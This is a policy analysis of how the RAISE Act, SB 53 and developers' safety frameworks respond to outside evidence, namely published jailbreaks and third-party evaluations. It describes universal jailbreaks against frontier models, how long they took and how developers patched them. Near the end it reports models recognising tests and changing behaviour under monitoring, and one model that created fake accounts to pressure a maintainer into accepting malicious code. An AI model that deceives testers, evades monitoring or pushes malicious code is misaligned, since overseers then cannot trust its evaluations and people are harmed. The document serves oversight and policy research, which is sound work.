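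Outside findings could also have counted as incidents under the old text. If a universal jailbreak cut the invented developer's success at blocking hazardous requests from 95 in 100 to 10, the state could have called that a critical failure of a technical control, which the developer would have had to report within 72 hours. Under the new text, the jailbreak alone is not a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so deception that an outside evaluator finds by testing for it is not an incident.

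### What a new paper changes under the Act

Suppose the invented developer finishes its yearly framework review in January 2027 and a university group publishes a much better elicitation method in February. The Act doesn't require another review until January 2028, and even then the developer only has to update the framework "as appropriate".

The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". This is much less demanding than the EU Code's standard, which is the forefront of research. A new method may never become a consensus practice if every developer waits for the others to adopt it. The developer also only has to describe what it does, so it could probably comply by explaining that its staff compare the framework with published industry guidance once a year.

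The word "any" suggests that a developer may have no criteria that trigger updates. A company that considers updates only at its yearly review could describe that review and nothing else.

A developer will probably add the new method to its tests for its next release, before the yearly review. Whenever a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Its framework must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use one extensively inside the company. A developer that releases a model every few months will therefore review its methods fairly often. But these rules don't require it to reassess an older model that is still on sale, and the developer defines in its own framework which modifications count as substantial.

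The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule the regulator accepts. This provision does not require the developer to make new assessments.

### The penalty for breaking one's own framework

The Act lets developers choose the criteria but makes those criteria binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If it fails to comply, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. For a company just above the Act's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

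As with the failure conditions in a Model Report, precise wording matters a lot. A precise promise is more useful than a vague one, but it also makes the developer easier to penalise. Suppose one developer promises to rerun its biology tests within 30 days of any published gain of 10 points on a comparable model, while another promises only to follow relevant research and update its assessments as appropriate. If both ignore the paper with the 25-point gain, the first has clearly broken its framework. The second can reply that it followed the research and thought no update was appropriate, and the attorney general would have to show that nobody there had really considered the paper.

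Outsiders have little power to start a case under the Act, which gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office that will administer the Act, but a research finding that has harmed nobody will seldom qualify.

It may also be unclear which document the law makes binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and leaves the specific definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 to separate compliance documents. In its plans for complying with SB 53, Anthropic presented one of these documents, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as the framework the law requires. If it does the same in New York, it could argue that a promise only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is not enforceable as part of its statutory framework. The attorney general could answer that the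 Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and that the policy fits this definition whatever Anthropic calls it.

### Can an old statement become misleading?

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. Suppose the hypothetical developer has claimed on its website since the model's release that its filters stop 95 of every 100 hazardous requests. A careful paper now puts the figure at 10, and the developer leaves the claim unchanged.

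Whether this is unlawful depends largely on whether leaving a page online counts as making a statement. The Act excepts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and the past tense suggests that the statement is judged as of the day it was published. The drafting history supports this reading, because the repealed text covered omissions and the new text doesn't mention them. On this reading, a page that was honest and reasonable when published in March does not become unlawful in September because of new research by someone else.

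One could reasonably argue the opposite, that a developer continues to make an undated claim in the present tense, because every new visitor reads that the filters work now. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted the government and the public to have "timely and accurate information", and a court that gave weight to this purpose could accept the argument. The argument would be much weaker if the page said that the filters had stopped 95 of 100 requests in tests in March, since that remains true. I expect companies' lawyers to prefer the dated version.

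Repeating the claim is riskier than leaving the old statement unchanged. If the developer puts the 95% figure in the system card for its next model, or in a summary it sends to the state, it makes a new statement after the paper has come out. The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a developer that sincerely disbelieved the paper would also need reasonable grounds, such as having tried the jailbreak and found that it no longer worked. The repealed text would have required the attorney general to show that the developer acted knowingly, and the new text does not. The ban on misleading statements therefore gives developers a reason to address contrary research before they next describe the risk, though probably not as soon as the research appears.

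### California, the New York regulator and a pending bill

California's SB 53 has similar wording on consensus best practices and on criteria that trigger updates. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), so developers have been writing frameworks with this language in mind for about a year. As in New York, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as such a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

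A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can settle some of these uncertainties by regulation. The Act allows it to adopt rules to implement the article and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example on what happened after an incident. The office could probably use this power to make developers report how they dealt with important outside findings. A rule requiring them to reopen a risk conclusion would be harder to justify, because the Act imposes no such duty for the rule to implement.

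Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would go further. S10456, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, aimed at preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would review the standards every year and, where necessary, update them to reflect changes in scientific understanding, technical advances, incidents and gaps in the existing rules.

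This would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk and, for the first time in New York, expressly connect a legal duty to new science. But the duty would fall on the regulator. If researchers published a new elicitation method, the office would have to be persuaded by it at the yearly review and then complete the state's rulemaking procedure before the requirements for developers' frameworks changed. That could easily take longer than a model stays on the market. The bill would be much more useful if the office used it to require every framework to have a trigger for outside evidence, because developers would then have to respond to each new finding without waiting for another regulation.

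### The triggers developers have written

The law leaves the choice to developers, and the frameworks of five leading companies contain only limited commitments to react to outside evidence, although the details differ.

Anthropic's policy has the most definite timetable. The company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Each report includes evaluations by Anthropic and, as appropriate, by external parties, along with other evidence the company considered. Credible outside research on a model should therefore appear in a report within about six months, half the interval New York allows between framework reviews.

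The policy also requires two kinds of analysis between reports, but both depend on Anthropic's own models. One is due when the company publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The other is due within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models do. A published jailbreak would trigger neither. The policy comes closest to an outside trigger when it requires the next report to consider whether decisions to use a model internally between reports look reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information that has come to light since then". It has no equivalent requirement for publicly released models, which outsiders are most likely to have evidence about.

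An earlier version, 2.2, had a trigger better suited to new elicitation methods. Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated", or once a model had at least four times the effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better algorithms. The company counted progress in elicitation in calendar time because nobody had a good way to measure it. Even so, the trigger accounted for the fact that better elicitation can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Version 3.0 replaced both triggers with the timetable for Risk Reports.

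Google DeepMind weakened its framework's language on monitoring after release in version 3.0. Under version 2.0, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would lead to updates of the safety case. In version 3.0, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Version 3.0 also dropped the earlier list of what the monitoring would draw on. DeepMind says "relevant high-quality research" informs its capability thresholds, but does not commit to responding to any particular finding. It issued version 3.1 in 2026.

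OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its second version, contains a clear trigger based on an outside event, but this trigger could lead OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. The company may adjust them if another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. The first version promised to continue enabling external research and government access to deepen the testing of OpenAI's models. The second has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, which gives the company more freedom to decide how much outside evidence it receives.

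Meta's 2025 framework made an unusually direct commitment to update, though one that relies on Meta's own observations. Meta wrote that it would observe its models in use to judge whether its safeguards and the framework itself were adequate, and added "We will update our Framework based on these observations". It also planned to design new assessments when work with experts revealed new threat scenarios. In 2026, Meta issued a much longer second version, which replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the measure for high-risk models.

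Until June 2026, xAI's framework made deployment conditional on a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model lies. The limit was lenient, but anyone with access to the model and the test could have checked it. If they had found a dishonesty rate above 50%, xAI would have had trouble denying that the model failed its criterion. In the new version, xAI applies acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" to each risk it identifies. Outside researchers can't show that a model fails these criteria, because nobody outside the company knows the thresholds.

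### How widespread the gap is

Stelling and Murray work with SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They and their colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it organises decisions about them, and the four areas have equal weight. The researchers scored each developer on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

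Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The results on new information were particularly poor. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside their own models, such as more capable attackers or cheaper ways to elicit dangerous skills. The other two, DeepMind and Meta, scored 50% and 25%. Seven companies scored 10% or less on how often they would repeat their evaluations, and seven did so on whether their assessments allowed for improvements made after training. None of the twelve promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference.

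Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure what companies promise in writing. A developer could follow new research without saying so in its framework, or promise to follow it and then not do so. The group also based its criteria on its own earlier proposal and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Several frameworks have changed since the study. These points affect the ranking more than the finding on outside risks, where most scores were close to zero. The written text is also the right thing to measure for a law that penalises broken promises.

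According to the study, a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For external risk monitoring, the best existing commitment is DeepMind's.

### What happens to triggers over time

A developer can also change its triggers after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studies how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, from seven companies, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would have learned of the change and its direction.

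Companies had published accounts of the changes for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They did not mention 30% of these at all. The share not fully disclosed rises to 64% when it includes changes for which the company named the general subject but left out the direction or substance. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

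Companies failed to fully identify 60% of changes to triggers and thresholds, but left only 18% entirely unmentioned. More often, they said that something in this area had changed without specifying what. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. One level had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the new version referred to acceleration from "historical rates" and omitted the number and dates. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic described the new timetable for Risk Reports but did not mention that it had removed the trigger based on a fourfold rise in effective compute.

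Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference almost disappears when only changes that went completely unmentioned are counted (33% against 30%), so it depends on the distinction between full and partial announcements, where the coders also disagreed most. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The finding that most changes weaken commitments is more robust, because it doesn't depend on that distinction and holds when any one company is removed from the data.

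A weakening in Zhu's sense does not always reduce safety. Anthropic removed a specific promise when it replaced its old triggers with a report every three to six months, but the change may well lead to more frequent assessments. Microsoft's revision is harder to defend. The company used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Legislators had set a yearly review as a minimum, and Microsoft seems to have taken it as a reason to do less.

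### Should developers write their own triggers?

The best argument for leaving triggers to developers is that they know most about their models and the evidence behind their risk conclusions. A legislator listing triggers in 2023 would probably have chosen amounts of training compute and missed the improvements that come from letting a model think for longer or use more tools. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If the developer can't do this, a state legislature is unlikely to do better. Anthropic also supported SB 53 partly because it leaves developers flexibility in implementing their safety measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks came before the laws and served as a foundation for them. Some early frameworks also had triggers more demanding than anything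 in the RAISE Act. For example, the South Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold.

But Naver has since replaced that criterion, and Anthropic its own early triggers. Both could cite good reasons, but developers also have an incentive to keep triggers vague. A precise trigger exposes them to penalties and may force them to repeat costly tests at an awkward moment, risks that a vague one mostly avoids. Competition strengthens this incentive. Anthropic explained its 2026 revision partly by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace, and the same reasoning applies to a developer that alone promises to reopen its assessments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy and says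 the revision broke promises on which many people had relied.

Publicity is supposed to counteract these incentives. According to Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it meant that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But in the three revisions Zhu studied from before SB 53 took effect, companies left 60% of material changes at least partly unidentified, and in the five from afterwards they left 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, and it may not have applied to every document in the sample. Still, a developer can meet the duty to justify a modification with a general explanation that never lists the changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. That would at least make it harder to drop a trigger unnoticed, and it would take little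 extra work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions.

A list of changes would not help where a developer had never written a trigger for outside evidence. The argument from expertise supports letting developers decide how large a gain in a test score should count, or which kinds of jailbreak matter for which model, but not letting them leave out outside evidence altogether. A law could require every framework to state which outside findings will reopen a risk conclusion, who decides whether a finding qualifies and how long the decision may take. It could let developers choose the answers. Some would still write weak ones, but regulators and researchers could compare them, and the attorney general would have something definite to enforce.

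## Published jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government research on more than 30 frontier systems. The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It didn't run every kind of test on every system, so it may have tested the safeguards of fewer than 30. With these jailbreaks, models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

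The time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak is more informative than whether one exists. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to undermine a risk conclusion, none of the conclusions about those systems would have held.

### How long the attacks took

The Institute compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a weakness that was already public. On the second, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long. The Institute expected a novice to need far longer.

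Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend best. The Institute's *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that jailbreaking a model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more robust (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. The 40-fold improvement therefore applies to one subject at some companies, and a developer can't assume it applies to its own model.

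In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The newest results mostly concern cybersecurity:

- In April, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports, including in tasks with many steps.
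- For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, the Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, takes this from Anthropic's own model card.
- In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed that the Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours.

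These times can't be read as a trend. The subjects differ, and the GPT-5.6 testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of its monitoring system and live feedback from its filters, none of which a real attacker would have.

### What the developers did

Developers usually responded with a patch. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the Institute reported. OpenAI acknowledged that the Institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, but judged the safeguards sufficient for general release.

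OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the safeguarded model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and after further work it solved none. The Institute's human experts, who had inside information, still got past the safeguards within hours, and their jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. A developer relying only on its automated search would have greatly overestimated how well its safeguards worked.

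OpenAI's next model had stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, announced in September, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The company doesn't attribute the improvement to the Institute in particular, but it had the outside findings to work with. Anthropic has been more explicit, writing that British and American government testers exposed blind spots in its filters and helped in "pressure-testing our assumptions".

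On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. The government acted because officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

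Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It had also set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said Amazon's finding fell within that margin. Anthropic defended its original judgement of the risk, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming work than before.

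The severity was disputed at the time. CNAS reports that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that officials called their informant a "highly credible trusted partner" while Anthropic spoke of "verbal evidence". The comparison with weaker models is good evidence for Anthropic's side, since it bears directly on what an attacker would gain. It is less clear how the UK result fits in. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the Institute had broken the model within hours. Both can be true if the Institute's jailbreak was narrower, or if it worked only on a version from before the release. (Anthropic also rejected another claimed jailbreak from the week of the launch as not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.)

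In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Amodei (2026) described the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out the company's voluntary steps towards the AI legislation he proposes. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

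Amodei presents this as Anthropic's own finding and cites no outside research as a reason for the pause. Outside testers may have contributed, since Anthropic works with several, but the pause can't be counted as a case of a published jailbreak delaying a release. His wording is also consistent with the filters being good enough for the less capable models already on sale, so pausing new releases doesn't commit Anthropic to reassessing its earlier conclusions about those models.

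OpenAI and Anthropic fixed specific jailbreaks and improved their safeguards, but neither announced that it had changed its conclusion about a released model's risk because of a jailbreak. The companies may have been reluctant to revisit their conclusions, or they may have already expected such jailbreaks.

### When a jailbreak was already allowed for

A developer can account for jailbreaks before release. It might assume that they will be rare, that they will take a lot of work to find, or that it will block them quickly. A jailbreak that fits those assumptions needs fixing but doesn't weaken the developer's justification for release. If a jailbreak is easier to find, works on more requests or lasts longer than the developer assumed, part of that justification no longer holds.

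In one version of the earlier example, the developer's model scores 60% without filters, so only the filters justify its release. The developer assumes that the lone biology graduate would need five days of full-time work to find a universal jailbreak, and that it would block the jailbreak two days later, forcing the graduate to start again. If S is the time spent searching and L is the time a jailbreak lasts, the graduate has a working jailbreak for L/(S + L) of the time, which is 2/7, or 29%, under these assumptions.

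That share matters because a weapons project takes many steps. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past its safeguards because it thinks an attacker in biology would probably need repeated, tailored help, which frequent refusals and bans would disrupt. An assistant that helps only some of the time is much less useful than one that nearly always does.

| What researchers find | Search time | Time until blocked | Share of time with access |
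|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak as the developer assumed | 5 days | 2 days | 29% |
| A cheaper one | Half a day | 2 days | 80% |
| A more lasting one | 5 days | 30 days | 86% |

If a university group publishes a jailbreak that took five days to find, about as long as the developer expected, the developer can block it and leave its risk assessment unchanged. If the group needed only half a day, the developer has to reassess the risk even if it blocks that jailbreak within the hour, because the next one will probably be quick to find too. A jailbreak that keeps working is just as damaging even if it took five days to find, so search time alone can be misleading.

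A jailbreak's breadth also affects risk. According to OpenAI, a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each would make the attack very expensive. Suppose each request has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that 50 in a row succeed is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If a universal jailbreak raises the chance per request to 99%, the chance of 50 successes rises to about 60%. A developer that had allowed only for narrow jailbreaks would have to reassess the risk.

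The Institute's hours are for experts, so a developer needs to convert them before comparing them with an assumption about a graduate. Five days of full-time work is about 40 hours. If an expert takes 7 hours, the developer's assumption still holds as long as the graduate is at least six times slower, which seems plausible. If an expert takes 10 minutes, the graduate would have to be 240 times slower. A developer would also need to adjust for the inside information that testers had on GPT-5.6, which surely saved them time, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

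Publication also reduces the time an attacker needs. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, the graduate can copy it in minutes, and the difference between expert and novice largely disappears until the developer blocks it. If the developer fixes it quickly, this lasts only two days, and then the graduate has to search again. But the developer has still learned how long the search took, and its conclusion depends on that figure.

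Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that covers some of the same questions. The scale scores a cyber jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic can raise the level, for instance if no fix is possible in the near term, but can't lower it. The first score depends on which tools exist at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before any tool could detect the flaw, and would score zero today. CNAS proposes similar criteria for the US government and adds whether a jailbreak still works in long, autonomous tasks.

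Both proposals would help people decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, much as an established scoring system does for ordinary software flaws, but they don't measure whether the developer had expected it. A developer that had assumed skilled attackers would find a level 3 jailbreak every few months may not need to change its conclusion when one appears. But even a level 1 jailbreak may be a reason to reassess if it took ten minutes and the developer had assumed weeks.

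### An assumption that outsiders can't see

This test is of little use to outsiders, because developers rarely publish what they assumed. OpenAI publishes more than most. In its GPT-5.6 system card, it writes that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and that it wants finding them to take attackers "considerable time and effort". It doesn't say whether six hours of an expert's time would count as considerable. Anthropic likewise expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones, and wrote that its filters make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". Neither company gives a number of hours that a researcher could show to be wrong.

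After almost any jailbreak, a developer can therefore say that it had allowed for it. Anthropic had better grounds than most for saying this about Fable 5, because it had warned at launch that full robustness was probably impossible and could show what weaker models did with the same task. But someone who doubted the company still had no stated limit to check Amazon's result against.

Outsiders can learn a little more from repeated tests. Suppose a developer expected a round of expert testing to have a one in four chance of producing a universal jailbreak. A single success would be unremarkable, but four in a row would have a probability of 1 in 256 if the rounds were independent. Testers learn from earlier rounds, so the rounds aren't fully independent, but four straight successes would still be a good reason to doubt the developer's assumption. The Institute succeeded in every round with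 GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with universal jailbreaks being rare for experts with that much access. These results are still quite consistent with real attackers taking much longer, because they lack that access.

OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold filter thresholds or the wording of monitoring instructions, but a weak reason to withhold how many expert hours the company assumed an attack would take. The Institute already publishes how long its attacks take, and an attacker learns little from knowing that the developer expected 40 hours rather than 20.

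European regulators are better placed than outside researchers to judge whether a jailbreak calls for an update under Measure 7.6 of the EU Code. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, so the AI Office can first ask a signatory what it assumed about its safeguards and how much of its safety margin under Measure 4.1 it set aside for their failure. A researcher who has just broken a model in six hours can only send the result to the developer and ask about those assumptions.

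## Evaluations by outside researchers

A third-party evaluation can make a model look more or less dangerous than its developer thought, whereas a published jailbreak can only make it look more dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading AI models had not significantly helped beginners finish a series of difficult laboratory tasks, which seems to be a reason to worry less. Ten months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. That finding is a reason to put less trust in good results.

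### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

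The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a common laboratory virus as a stand-in. The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models raising a beginner's success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

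Other measures favored the AI group. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

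The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose a developer had thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the models doubled a beginner's odds, and a 70% chance that they made no difference. A trial like this one would find nothing significant 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% of the time in the second. After a null result, the developer should lower its 30% only to 22%. A significant benefit in the same trial would have raised it to 76%. (This counts only whether the main result was significant. The AI group's slightly lower success rate is a reason to go below 22%, and its faster progress on single tasks is a reason not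 to.)

### Relaxing a conclusion because of good news

The trial does rule out some fears about mid-2025 models. For example, a developer that had expected 40% of beginners with AI to finish the sequence was wrong, at least under these conditions. Models were outperforming experts on some written biology benchmarks, yet beginners gained little from them in the lab, so a developer that had inferred the danger from benchmark scores alone had probably overestimated it.

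It is much harder to justify weaker safeguards on this basis. The lone graduate whom the hypothetical developer considers may have more training than these participants and could spend more than 156 hours on the project. Participants also couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since it supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require participants to combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

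The result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for the last five days. In the month the paper appeared, Anthropic's risk report already covered Claude Opus 4.6, as METR noted in its review.

How quickly the trial's findings go out of date depends on why people failed. In DNA assembly, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, which a better model could fix in a single release. But both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn by watching. That obstacle may last longer, although 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at, and the next group of beginners may be better at using these tools. A developer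 could cite the trial for the general claim that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text, but hardly for the claim that its latest model gives beginners little help.

It is unclear whether any developer has relied on the trial to relax a risk conclusion. Anthropic instead reported in September 2026, seven months after the paper, that its newest model had probably passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Developers had a chance to know about the trial, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the trial's advisory board.

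### When a model suspects a test

AISI's figure of 96% concerns a different kind of evaluation, in which testers give a model opportunities to misbehave and watch what it does. Such tests are useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. If a model behaves better because it recognizes the test, testers learn little about how it would behave otherwise.

If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no bad behaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, by a rough statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of clean trials. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and those 960 provide no evidence of how it behaves otherwise, only 40 useful trials remain. By the same rule, the rate could then be as high as 7.5%.

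At worst, a model that suspects it is being tested behaves differently than it would in ordinary use, which makes the results unrepresentative. But a model can also consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or behave the same way regardless. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, the tests might still be representative. Tests could also overstate the risk rather than understate it, because a model that thinks no real person is affected may take liberties it would otherwise avoid. Still, there is some evidence of a real effect. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, AISI found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude more generally that many of the properties that let people catch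 a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different way of measuring the problem, which Anthropic has used. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's 96%, which is how often it occurred to the model that it might be in a test, whether or not this seemed to affect its choices.

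Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. In a post, cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their own confidence. The objection seems fair, because if awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, it matters a great deal whether the model usually chose to be more careful.

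Uncertainty about whether models can detect tests has already complicated one reassessment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, the model created fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting its malicious code. Both organisations then investigated the model's alignment and agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, in which case the risk has fallen, or from the newer models detecting the test, in which case the risk may not have changed.

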